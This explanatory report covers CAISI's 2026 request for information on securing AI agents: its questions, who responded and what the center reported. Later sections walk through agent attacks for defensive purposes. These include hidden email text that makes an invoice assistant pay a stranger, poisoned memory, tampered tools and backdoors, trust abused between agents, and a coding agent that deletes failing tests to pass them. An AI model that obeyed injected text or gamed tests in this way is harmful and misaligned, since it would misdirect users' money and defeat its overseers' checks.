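# CAISI's 2026 Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems

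## What did CAISI ask, and why?

On January 8, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how attackers can subvert AI agents and how developers and users can protect and test them. An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill, as well as producing text. CAISI published its questions as a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The four-page notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), contains 24 lettered questions under five topics. NIST announced the request on its website on January 12, and comments closed on March 9. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues set out CAISI's reading of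 the answers in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026, NIST AI 800-5).

### The center and its request

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods, technical standards and security guidance. Under President Biden, it gained an office for advanced AI, the US AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he planned to turn the institute into CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The office stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

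According to the trade publication CIO Dive, CAISI tests AI models for weaknesses, develops methods for such tests and works with companies on voluntary standards. It cannot license a model, forbid its sale or fine its maker. In June 2026 it still had no statute of its own, though a House committee had just advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An Associated Press story of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a new director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. These changes all came after the comments closed,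 while the center was deciding what to do with them.

A request for information is one of the least demanding ways for a US agency to consult the public. Nobody has to respond, and the agency doesn't propose anything in it. In rulemaking, by contrast, an agency publishes a draft rule, must respond to significant comments, and then issues a binding rule. After a request for information, the agency can write a summary, draft guidance, or do nothing, and it doesn't have to explain its choice to commenters. This makes the influence of comments hard to trace, because the agency doesn't have to record which ones affected its decisions.

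The legal authority that NIST cited fits this modest purpose. It covers AI measurement research and best practices, compiling data, running a clearinghouse for scientific information and helping industry improve its products. NIST promised only that responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations, measurement methods and technical guidelines. It was a little firmer in its January 12 announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which said the input would inform future voluntary guidelines and contribute to CAISI's own research. Private companies may ignore NIST's guidance, but federal agencies have to apply some of it to their own systems, and any customer can write it into a contract. A comment that changed guidance used in these ways could therefore end up binding many people who never read the request or the comments.

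NIST accepted comments only through regulations.gov and warned that it would post all relevant ones without redaction. It asked for concrete examples and case studies, but a company that had suffered an embarrassing breach or knew of an unfixed vulnerability had good reason to leave that out of a public comment. The procedure therefore favored general advice and product descriptions over incident data.

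The request and the comments on it use the terms "AI" and "CAISI", but federal documents since the autumn of 2026 mostly use "SI" and "CAISSI". On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *AI by any other name?* by Dickey explained that SI in the order covers whatever the existing statutory definition of AI covers, so the label does not mean that a system outthinks humans. Statutes and earlier documents keep their wording, the law firm Wiley noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). CAISI was renamed CAISSI but is still industry's primary contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Government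 websites now use both sets of terms, as Giella (2026) found at the State and Energy departments in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's own news list uses SI in the newest items and AI in the older ones.

### Why agents, and why in January 2026

CIO Dive reported that by the time of the request, many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding or planning for their flaws, and in doing so had opened new routes into their networks. The worry was greatest for critical infrastructure, where a computer network may control industrial machinery. CAISI's technical staff had also shown in their own tests that attackers can hijack agents, making them carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

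NIST gave two kinds of reason in the notice. The first is that security failures may affect public safety, and in future could endanger critical infrastructure or contribute to catastrophes on the scale of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The second is commercial. Insecure agents are less reliable and less useful, which slows their adoption, and wide adoption would make the US economy more competitive. NIST gave the commercial reason at least as much space as the first, and it matches how the center saw its job. CAISI's chief of staff presented its focus areas on March 27, less than three weeks after comments closed, and the list began with the spread of AI through the US economy (NIST, 2026). It also included secure deployment, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

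The security questions are still serious, but this context helps explain why CAISI asked so much about practices companies could adopt soon and nothing about whether some agents are too dangerous to deploy.

### What an AI agent system is

NIST defined an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions.

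A generative AI model by itself turns input into output, usually text into text. The scaffold is the ordinary software around it. In an email assistant, for example, the scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as tools for searching the inbox, reading a message and sending a reply. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffold reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the job is done or something stops it. The model has no direct access to the mail server, so its output has an effect only when the scaffold acts on it, using the passwords and permissions the scaffold holds.

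An agent's actions are "discretionary" in that the model chooses the order of steps as it runs, whereas a programmer fixes the order in a script beforehand. The model bases its choices partly on whatever it has just read, which may include an email from a stranger. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* distinguished agents, which can complete a task on their own, from chatbots, which work by interacting with a user.

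NIST said an AI agent system may also include several sub-agents and software that coordinates them, and noted that people can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. It treated "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for AI agent systems.

### The security vocabulary

NIST wrote for security specialists and used several of their terms without explaining them. Three of these name what security is meant to protect. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without permission. Availability means that data and systems work when their rightful users need them. An email agent violates confidentiality if it forwards a private message to an outsider, and integrity if it rewrites a contract in the user's files. If it deletes the inbox, the user loses availability and probably integrity too.

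The principle of least privilege gives a person or program only the access its task requires. An agent that drafts email replies, for example, needs to read mail and save drafts, but not to send or delete anything. A zero trust architecture checks each request for access on its own merits, even when the request comes from inside the company's network, where older designs would have allowed it. Both ideas predate today's agents by decades or nearly so, and NIST named them as cybersecurity practices that organizations already apply to agents. The fit is imperfect because least privilege works best when someone can list in advance what a task requires, and much of the appeal of agents is that people don't have to make that list.

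NIST also mentioned newer measures that have no close equivalent in older software. One is an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to rank instructions by source, so that instructions from the developer or user take priority over those in a web page. Another is a set of agent designs built around trusted models, such as designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

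Respondents returned again and again to a handful of NIST's existing publications ("SP" stands for Special Publication):

- The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that want to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI, security being one of them.
- SP 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls, meaning specific safeguards such as limits on user accounts or the logging of events, for information systems of every kind.
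- SP 800-218A adapts NIST's advice on writing secure software to the development of generative AI models.
- SP 800-61 gives recommendations for preparing for, detecting, handling and recovering from security incidents.
- SP 800-63 contains the guidelines on digital identity: how to establish who someone is online and how to check it each time they log in.

In the notice, NIST cited the framework, its supplement for generative AI, SP 800-53, SP 800-218A, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. It did not cite SP 800-61, which covers incident response, or SP 800-63, which covers digital identity. Those topics came up largely because respondents raised them.

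### Three sources of risk

An agent can have the same defects as other software, such as a faulty login check or a bug in how it handles memory. NIST asked instead about the risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, and it grouped those risks by their source.

An attack may start with adversarial data. In data poisoning, an attacker slips corrupted examples into the model's training data. An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. The model may then follow them as if they came from the user. In both cases, the attacker only has to write something that will reach the model and doesn't have to break into anything.

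The model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone deliberately built in and that a particular trigger activates. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model inherits any backdoor in it, and ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

A model can also damage confidentiality, integrity or availability when no one has attacked or tampered with anything. NIST's examples were specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives, meaning aims that differ from those of the people it works for. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make all the failing tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. It has followed the instruction and used only the access it had, but it has damaged the integrity of the project. NIST chose to include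 such cases in a request about security, although security specialists usually begin from an adversary. These cases fit because NIST defined the category by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, regardless of the cause.

These categories overlap. The notice puts data poisoning under adversarial data, but NIST's announcement four days later used it as the example of an insecure model, the category that had held backdoors. Both placements are defensible, because poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. The announcement's version is probably more useful to people who deploy agents. They can filter or restrict what an agent reads, but if the model was poisoned before they received it, they can only examine it, distrust it or choose another.

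The two texts also differ on where the novel risks come from. The notice attributes them to the models inside agents, while the announcement attributes them to combining a model's output with the functions of other software. The second wording seems closer to the truth, because a model that is easily tricked does little harm until a scaffold connects it to something like a bank account. It also leaves more room for remedies that don't change the model, an approach respondents later argued over.

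### What was in scope

NIST limited the request to agent systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state", which it explained as persistent changes outside the system itself. This scope is narrower than its definition of an agent. A system that picks its own tools but can only look things up would meet the definition but might fall outside the request.

NIST said it was not seeking general information on the security of generative AI, practices for chatbots or for retrieval-augmented generation systems that do not act autonomously, or feedback on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Retrieval-augmented generation systems look up relevant documents and give them to a model so that it can write a better answer. Respondents could still raise any of these subjects if they tied it directly to the security of agents. For example, a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its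 instructions would be relevant if the response discussed it as a way to take over an agent built on the same model.

The request excluded misuse, where attackers use their own agents to do harm, but covered attacks on other people's agents. A criminal using his own agent to break into a hospital's network would fall outside the request. If he instead emailed the hospital hidden instructions that led its own scheduling agent to send out patient records, the case would fall inside. NIST gave no reason for this distinction, but it already had draft guidelines on misuse that cover agents in offensive cyber operations.

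Three cases show how the test of lasting outside effects works in practice.

A retailer's agent that reads customer complaints and issues refunds is clearly in scope, because a refund changes a record in a payment system and moves money, and both changes remain after the agent shuts down.

A company's assistant might answer employees' questions about parental leave by retrieving passages from the staff handbook, and have no other tools. NIST excluded this kind of retrieval system. A wrong answer may lead an employee to do something unwise, but the employee takes that action, not the assistant.

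A research agent that can search the web and open pages, but can write only to its own notes, is a borderline case. The notes are part of the system, so changes to them do not count. But opening a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry information. If a malicious page gets the agent to open an address containing a passage from a confidential file, the attacker's server keeps a record of the passage. The agent is in scope if judged by what it can do, even though its designer meant it only to read. NIST's word "capable" favors this reading. It also serves the request better, because such a leak is a loss of confidentiality through indirect prompt injection, the notice's leading example. The case suggests that hardly any agent with an internet connection is safely read-only.

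### The 24 questions

The table summarizes each lettered question and marks the nine that CAISI asked respondents to prioritize if they had limited time.

| Question | What CAISI wanted to know | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Threats** | | |
| 1(a) | Which threats are unique to agents, compared with traditional software | Yes |
| 1(b) | How threats vary with the model, scaffold, tools, hosting and use | |
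| 1(c) | How far threats hold back the adoption of agents | |
| 1(d) | How threats have changed and where they are heading | Yes |
| 1(e) | Which threats are unique to systems of several agents | |
| **2. Practices** | | |
| 2(a) | Which controls and processes improve security, and how mature they are | Yes |
| 2(b) | How the effectiveness of controls varies between systems | |
| 2(c) | How controls may have to change as agents and threats develop | |
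| 2(d) | What is different about patching and updating agents | |
| 2(e) | Which existing guidelines matter most, who follows them, and where they fit badly | Yes |
| **3. Assessment** | | |
| 3(a) | How to find threats during development and detect incidents after deployment | Yes |
| 3(b) | How to assess one particular system, and what information that takes | Yes |
| 3(c) | What documentation model developers should pass on to those who build agents | |
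| 3(d) | What security documentation users get at present | |
| **4. Deployment environments** | | |
| 4(a) | How to limit what an agent can reach | Yes |
| 4(b) | How to alter environments to reduce risk, and how to undo unwanted actions | Yes |
| 4(c) | How people manage an agent's dealings with outside parties and systems | |
| 4(d) | How to monitor environments for threats | Yes |
| 4(e) | Whether agents are common on the open internet, and how to track their traffic | |
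| **5. Additional considerations** | | |
| 5(a) | What would speed up the adoption of security practices | |
| 5(b) | Where government collaboration is most urgent or most useful | |
| 5(c) | Where research should concentrate | |
| 5(d) | What other countries do, and with what benefits and drawbacks | |
| 5(e) | What fields outside AI and cybersecurity can teach | |

In much of the first topic, NIST asked how the security threats to agents differ from those to traditional software, and how the threats to groups of agents differ from those to single agents. The answers bear on what CAISI should do next, since old threats call for existing guidance and new ones may call for more. In Question 1(b), it also asked about circumstances on which a threat might depend, including whether the components run on a company's own premises, in the cloud, or on devices at the edge of a network.

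Under the second topic, question 2(a) covers three kinds of defense. Model controls include training that makes the model harder to fool with injected instructions. System controls include limits on data and tools, and continuous monitoring. Human controls include having people approve consequential actions or decide which networks the agent may use. NIST did not rank the three, but it asked how mature each method is in research and in practice. The distinction matters because a defense can do well in a paper years before anyone runs it at scale.

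Question 2(e) has most clearly shaped later discussion of the request. It covers which existing guidelines apply to agents, how many developers and deployers follow them, what prevents wider adoption, and whether any established best practice is wrong for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) treats the whole request as a question about whether NIST's frameworks need extensions for agents. That fairly describes 2(e) and what many respondents discussed, but most of the notice concerns threats and techniques that frameworks need not mention.

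The third topic is evidence. Question 3(a) covers finding weaknesses before release and detecting incidents afterwards. In question 3(c), NIST recognized that the firm that builds an agent often did not build the model inside it and may know little about how that model was made. NIST asked what information the model's developer should share, whether the answer differs for open-source models, and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. The notice uses the word "mandatory" only in this question about the risks of disclosure.

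The fourth topic is the agent's environment, which is wherever it acts, such as a folder, a company network, a factory floor or the open web. NIST asked about confining the agent and about rolling back what it has done. Rollback is easier to picture for a file with saved versions than for an email that someone has already read. Question 4(c) lists what an agent may interact with: people who never chose to use it, websites and old computer systems, machinery, login systems and source code, and other agents. Question 4(d) includes the legal and privacy problems of monitoring, since a complete log of an email agent's actions would also record somebody's correspondence.

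The fifth topic is the broadest, and it is the one place where respondents could say outright what they wanted from government.

The notice has no separate question on agent identity, meaning credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. Question 4(c) comes closest, because it mentions authentication mechanisms among the counterparties. The notice also doesn't address who should pay when an agent causes damage. Respondents could still raise both subjects, because NIST called its list non-exhaustive and invited any other relevant information.

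### What the priority list left out

The nine priority questions are 1(a) and 1(d) on threats, 2(a) and 2(e) on practices, 3(a) and 3(b) on assessment, and 4(a), 4(b) and 4(d) on deployment environments. They cover what is new about the threats and how they may change, what works against them, which guidelines apply, how to find weaknesses and assess a system, and how to limit, undo and monitor what an agent does. These are sensible priorities for an office that meant to write technical guidelines.

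The omissions from the list are more surprising. Questions 1(e), 2(b) and 4(c) explicitly mention systems of several agents, but none of them made the list, although NIST's own definition allowed for such systems. Patching and both questions on documentation are also missing. So is 1(c), on whether security fears hold back adoption, even though adoption was one of the main reasons NIST gave for issuing the request. The whole fifth topic is left out, including the question of what government should do.

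CAISI did not explain the selection. It offered the list to respondents "with limited bandwidth" and said it would consider every relevant comment, so respondents could answer all 24 questions or just the nine on the list. If few comments in the docket discuss patching or groups of agents, which are not on the list, respondents may have thought these problems minor, or they may have answered only the questions CAISI prioritized.

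## Who answered, and what did CAISI report?

CAISI's priority list seems to have influenced which questions people answered. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket, the public file of the request and its comments, in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They linked to 72 filings and noted which questions each one addressed. They listed specific lettered questions for 39 filings and only broad topics for nearly all the others. Each of the nine priority questions appears in more than 20 of those 39 entries, while none of the other fifteen appears in more than 17.

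Eight entries cover patching, and four cover the question about other countries. Three of those four filers, Twilio, Autodesk and PwC, answered all 24 questions. So the small number of entries on patching probably reflects its absence from the priority list more than respondents' indifference. Threats to groups of agents were also not on the list, but 16 entries cover them.

### The respondents

Businesses wrote most of the 72 filings on the list. The filings come from 71 filers because CrowdStrike, a security company, filed twice. About 40 of the filers are individual companies and another 11 are trade associations. In its January announcement, NIST asked for insights from industry, academia and the security community, and most of the filers came from those groups.

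The AI model developers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all filed responses. So did Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine; Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models; and Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint industry body, asked the government in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) to invest in research on prompt injection and in ways of evaluating agents.

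Many other companies, including Cloudflare, Cisco, Red Hat, Databricks, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, sell the software and networks on which agents run, or products to guard them. A smaller group, of which Okta is the best known, sells identity products, which establish who or what is logging in and what it may do. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that has maintained standards behind such products for nearly two decades, also responded. Its subgroup that studies threats to AI identity systems wrote the *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

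JPMorgan Chase filed its own comment, and the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute filed one together. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more and more banks want agents to handle exchanges of assets, and the two associations asked for guidance specific to finance. Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir, which all do defense work, also commented.

The trade associations that responded included CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, and ACT, which represents smaller app developers. Two others, CTIA and USTelecom, represent telecom operators.

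Academic respondents included researchers at Princeton, a lab at the Wharton business school and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The MIT team behind the 2025 AI Agent Index also responded and attached its paper. The Computing Community Consortium, which the National Science Foundation funds, answered jointly with the Computing Research Association. They wanted NIST to give companies incentives to build security into AI systems from the start, since much security work still happens after a product's design or release.

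Think tanks with different politics responded. The Competitive Enterprise Institute described its perspective as free-market in *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which works on national security, cited reporting on state-sponsored hackers and research on Russian information warfare. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation also filed comments.

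Fewer responses came from civil society. Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. Members of the Integrity Institute, a group concerned with online platforms, contributed its *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with corporate and civil-society partners, also responded.

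Two filers on the list had some official standing. The California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, commented mainly on assessment and the broad fifth topic. Japan's national body on the international standards committee for AI wrote mainly about assessment.

Other respondents were very small. Taylor (2026) wrote *Docket NIST-2025-0035* as the founder of TrustMyBot, which develops certification for agents that buy and sell. Piller (2026) signed *Response to NIST Request for Information* as founder and chief executive of Experiential AGI, and proposed treating the relationship between human and machine as the basic unit of agent security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that individuals also commented, but private citizens hardly appear in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup because it lists filers by organization or project.

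The list contains no hospital, electric utility, consumer group or labor union. The absence of hospitals and utilities matters because danger to critical infrastructure was one of NIST's reasons for asking. Banks and telecom companies also count as critical infrastructure, but an attack on a bank's agent is a different problem from an attack on an agent that controls pumps or turbines. Some of the missing groups may have filed, because the list is incomplete. For example, it omits the Future of Life Institute, the Integrity Institute and the Computing Community Consortium.

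### How many comments were there?

Published figures for the docket range from about 80 to more than 930, and they count different things.

The highest count comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which reported as the comment period closed that more than 930 organizations and individuals had submitted comments, "according to the docket". Dockets on Regulations.gov display a running total of comments received, which can exceed the number of separate documents. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments* explains that the total includes every person who signs a petition or form letter, so the total on the service's dockets is often higher than the number of comments a visitor can open.

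Someone who attaches a file to a comment can enter how many people or organizations it represents, and the site adds that number to the total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes how two analysts tested this in July 2026 on an unrelated notice about public lands. The notice showed 310 comments in the morning. They filed one comment and entered 999,999 as the number it represented. The next day, the notice showed a total of over a million, with 301 comments posted.

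For its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the site's figures to compare how many comments agencies received. It found that some totals did not match the number of comments submitted and left the totals out of the report.

A second estimate of the number of comments comes from the docket's numbering. Documents are numbered individually from 0001, NIST's notice, and the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam link to run from 0012 to 0535. If NIST posted a comment under nearly every number, the docket holds a little over 530 comments. It may hold more, because their list is selective and may not include the last filing.

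That leaves a gap of roughly 400 between the reported total and the numbers on the list. Joint filings could explain it, because a trade association that entered the number of its member companies would have added all of them to the total. Unposted comments could also explain it. Jenkins Law Library (2021) quoted the site's guidance that agencies may withhold submissions containing private or proprietary information, and in 2019 GAO found an agency that posts only one example of a set of duplicates. NIST had promised to post all relevant comments, which would still let it withhold irrelevant ones. There is no public evidence about which of these happened, and NIST's page for its summary of the comments gives no official count.

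The lowest figure, Wallsten and Oh Lam's "over 80 substantive comments", is a judgment about quality, and they don't define "substantive". Their list has only 72 entries. The number of filings also differs from the number of respondents, because CrowdStrike filed two comments and the bankers filed one jointly. The safest description of the total is that several hundred comments reached the docket.

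### What CAISI reported

In NIST's record, the summary, AI 800-5, is dated May 18, ten weeks after comments closed. Jared Riggs, Maia Hamin, Neil Perry, Benjamin Edelman and Peter Cihon wrote it, and they give three main findings in the abstract.

Commenters "widely agreed" that agents present novel security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. They also expressed "widespread agreement" that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting to protect agents satisfactorily. On government's role, Riggs and colleagues wrote only that commenters "identified a number of roles", including guidance on implementation, help with sharing information and the promotion of standards. This wording does not show whether most commenters wanted all three or only a few wanted each.

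The abstract gives no percentages and no threshold for "wide" agreement. It also leaves unclear whether the agreement on adoption was among all commenters or only those who raised the subject. This matters because only nine of the 39 detailed entries in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup include question 1(c), on adoption. Nine entries are a narrow base for a claim about the whole docket, though other respondents may well have discussed adoption under a different heading.

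The wording of the request also made some of this agreement likely. In Question 1(a), CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, which assumes that some are. A security specialist who believed that agents raise no new problems had less reason to respond than someone with a new threat to describe. This objection applies less to the second finding. In Question 2(e), CAISI asked both which existing guidelines matter and where they fit badly, so respondents could call the old guidance sufficient or useless, and most seem to have taken a position in between.

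Wallsten and Oh Lam read the same docket but did not write the questions, so their account is a partial check on CAISI's. They too found that respondents considered agents different from traditional software, and they called extending NIST's existing frameworks "the single most common position". This makes it more likely that CAISI described the filings fairly. But their wording is no more exact than CAISI's, since they attributed that position to "almost everyone" and then listed six names. They also warned that they had picked filings they found noteworthy and did not necessarily agree with them.

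### What a docket can show

A docket is good evidence of what respondents are willing to say in public, including which problems they acknowledge, which remedies they favor and where they disagree with others. It is much weaker evidence of how common a view is outside the docket, because respondents choose whether to comment. Detailed comments take staff time, and organizations with something to gain or lose from NIST's guidance are more likely to spend it.

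Many of the respondents sell the remedy they recommend. Taylor, whose company develops certification for agents, told NIST that current efforts lack a way to evaluate whether an agent is fit to do business. Okta sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy sells domain names and proposed a naming service for agents that is based on domain names. The Better Identity Coalition wants any discussion of agent security to begin with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Wallsten and Oh Lam also noticed that several filers on identity were promoting their own approaches as the foundation for everyone else.

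Other respondents would benefit from having fewer requirements to meet. Trade associations whose members build or use agents mostly asked for voluntary guidance, as one would expect whether or not such guidance works.

This doesn't make the advice wrong. A company that sells defenses sees attacks on many customers, and may have gone into the business because the problem is real. But many vendors could agree that a control is essential without any of them having shown that it stops attacks. Showing that requires attacking agents with and without the control and comparing how often the attacks succeed. If a filing reports such a test, its conclusion should be judged on the test, regardless of how many other filings repeat it.

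Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed a comment, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded. Counting these as five independent opinions would overstate the support for the positions they share.

Agreement is more informative when it goes against a respondent's interest. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Frontier Model Forum argued that agents need at least one layer of deterministic enforcement, meaning a fixed rule in ordinary software that allows or blocks an action whatever the model produces. The forum's members sell models and would benefit if people believed that better models were enough protection, so its position is some evidence that the layer is needed. Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for the same layer, but both sell security software, so their support is weaker evidence.

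## Which threats did respondents call new?

Respondents worried most about indirect prompt injection, which Wallsten and Oh Lam called the consensus top threat in the docket. They also described corrupted memory, compromised tools, excessive permissions and failures that spread between agents. All of these have precedents in ordinary software security, so it is more useful to ask which old defenses no longer work than whether the threats are new.

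### A payment nobody ordered

Suppose a small business has an AI assistant that can read email, look up suppliers and pay invoices. The owner asks it to read the morning's email and pay whatever is due.

1. The scaffold sends the model the developer's instructions, the owner's request and a list of tools.
2. The model asks for the new messages. The scaffold fetches them and adds their text to the model's next input.
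3. One message comes from a stranger. It looks like a routine note from a supplier, but it also contains text meant for the assistant, perhaps in lettering too pale for a person to notice, that directs a payment to the stranger's account.
4. The model treats that text as an instruction and produces a payment order with the stranger's account number in it.
5. The scaffold finds the order correctly formed and carries it out with the owner's credentials. The bank receives a valid order from an authorized customer.

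The model may well ignore the hidden text, but the stranger can keep sending messages until one works.

Perplexity's comment, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), explains why step 4 is possible. Developers label each part of the input by its role, such as developer or user, but the model receives everything, including the labels, as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes). Training in an instruction hierarchy gives some labels priority, but nothing in the model's architecture prevents low-priority text from steering the output. Models also tend to favor recent text, and the stranger's email arrives after the owner's request.

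The task makes the problem worse because an honest invoice also includes whom to pay, how much and by when, and the assistant has to act on that information. So it can't disregard everything in an email that resembles an instruction.

Database programmers faced a similar problem long ago. An attacker would type a command into a web form, and a poorly written program would pass it to the database, which ran it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) cited the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which concluded that for this reason it may be impossible to eliminate prompt injection fully. The Frontier Model Forum called prompt injection "currently unsolved".

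Respondents disagreed about how new indirect prompt injection is. Mallah wrote that it has no analog in conventional security. Li and colleagues described it as the latest, and perhaps the worst, case of an old problem, the mixing of code and data. Their account is more convincing, because the email attack has the same structure as the database attack. The lack of a reliable fix is new. Li and colleagues also reported that newer models are generally better at ranking instructions, but most of the tests used harmless conflicts, such as contradictory rules about capital letters.

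If the owner had pasted the same email into a chatbot without tools, the worst result would have been a misleading summary, and the owner could still have noticed something odd before paying. Anthropic (2026) described this as the difference between a bad answer and a bad action. TechNet (2026), a trade group of technology executives, added that the path from a manipulated model to real harm is shorter and faster in an agent, and often harder to see. Tools also give attackers more ways in, because each one can bring in outside text and a long task may use many of them.

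### Memory that outlasts the attack

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a summary of a document. Suppose the stranger's email says that a regular supplier has changed banks, but doesn't ask for a payment. The assistant saves the new account number. A month later, the real supplier sends an invoice, and the assistant pays the stranger.

Anthropic called this persistent memory poisoning and explained that it is hard to catch because any filter would have checked the email when it arrived. By the time of the payment, the assistant is reasoning normally from notes it already trusts. An agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken guess and then treating it as settled. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) noted in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a comment from the Center for a New American Security, that a compromise can last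 indefinitely if the notes carry over from one run to the next.

Security engineers already knew about stored attacks. A website that displays visitors' comments, for example, has to prevent a comment from attacking the next person who reads it. Agents differ because they write the stored record themselves, in ordinary prose, as part of their normal work. A database can reject a date entered in a price field, but that kind of check can't detect a false sentence about a supplier's bank.

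### Compromised tools and components

Anthropic argued that agents add a second danger to the long-standing risk of malicious or tampered components from software suppliers. A compromised tool can run harmful code, as any bad component can, but the text it returns also goes straight into the model's input, where it can work as a prompt injection. For example, an attacker who controls an assistant's currency converter can make it return an exchange rate along with instructions for the assistant.

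The risk is greatest for tools that run on someone else's servers. A user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep using that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user has approved it. Other online services carry a similar risk, but the programs that use them usually accept only a narrow kind of data and can't be redirected by instructions in it. Li and colleagues noted that attackers can also alter a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool.

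The model itself may contain a backdoor. The Frontier Model Forum cited research showing that an inexact version of the backdoor's trigger may also activate it. That makes accidental activation more likely, but it may also make the backdoor easier for testers to find.

Other flaws in agent products are entirely conventional. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and messaging apps. Li and colleagues reported that its plugins run inside its central program and inherit that program's privileges. They also described a flaw (CVE-2026-25253 in the public vulnerability catalog) that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The attack did not depend on the model's behavior. TechNet reported that practitioners find many of the most consequential weaknesses where systems connect, such as exposed passwords and missing checks on who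 may use a tool. It gave no figures, but the OpenClaw case fits that description.

### Too much permission

Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant that handles invoices shouldn't have full access to the company's bank account. The principle goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which Li and colleagues cited as a foundation of the field. Mallah nevertheless found that agent frameworks commonly hold broad credentials that never expire and need no new approval for each action. An attacker who takes over such an agent can use all of its accounts. Mallah called this a basic design failure, which suggests an old mistake more than a new threat.

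The new part is that an agent, rather than a person, holds the permissions. Li and colleagues pointed out that desktop systems give people wide privileges on the assumption that most act in good faith, fear of getting caught deters many of the rest, and people work fairly slowly. A bookkeeper who can pay invoices could send the company's money to a friend, but would probably hesitate, and a colleague might notice the second payment. An agent isn't deterred by the risk of losing a job, and it can make a hundred payments before anyone checks. Permissions that are tolerable for a bookkeeper may therefore be too broad for an agent doing the same work.

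Tool access is also hard to restrict in a general assistant. Anthropic noted that an agent built for one workflow can be limited to a narrow set of tools, but one meant to handle any request needs broader access, so it has to rely more on other safeguards.

### Failures that spread between agents

The business might split the work so that the agent reading strangers' mail can't spend money, and a second agent, which never sees the mail, makes payments. A stranger's email could still lead the first agent to report an urgent invoice, and the second would then receive the request from a source it trusts.

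Security specialists call the second agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Li and colleagues described this as a classic vulnerability. According to Anthropic, agents add a new difficulty because an agent is likely to trust another agent's report more than a raw email, so the attacker's text gains authority as it passes along the chain. Agents also write to each other in natural language, which leaves more room for persuasion than the fixed, checkable formats that conventional programs usually use. Anthropic also noted that splitting work among agents can improve security if it confines untrusted material to one of them.

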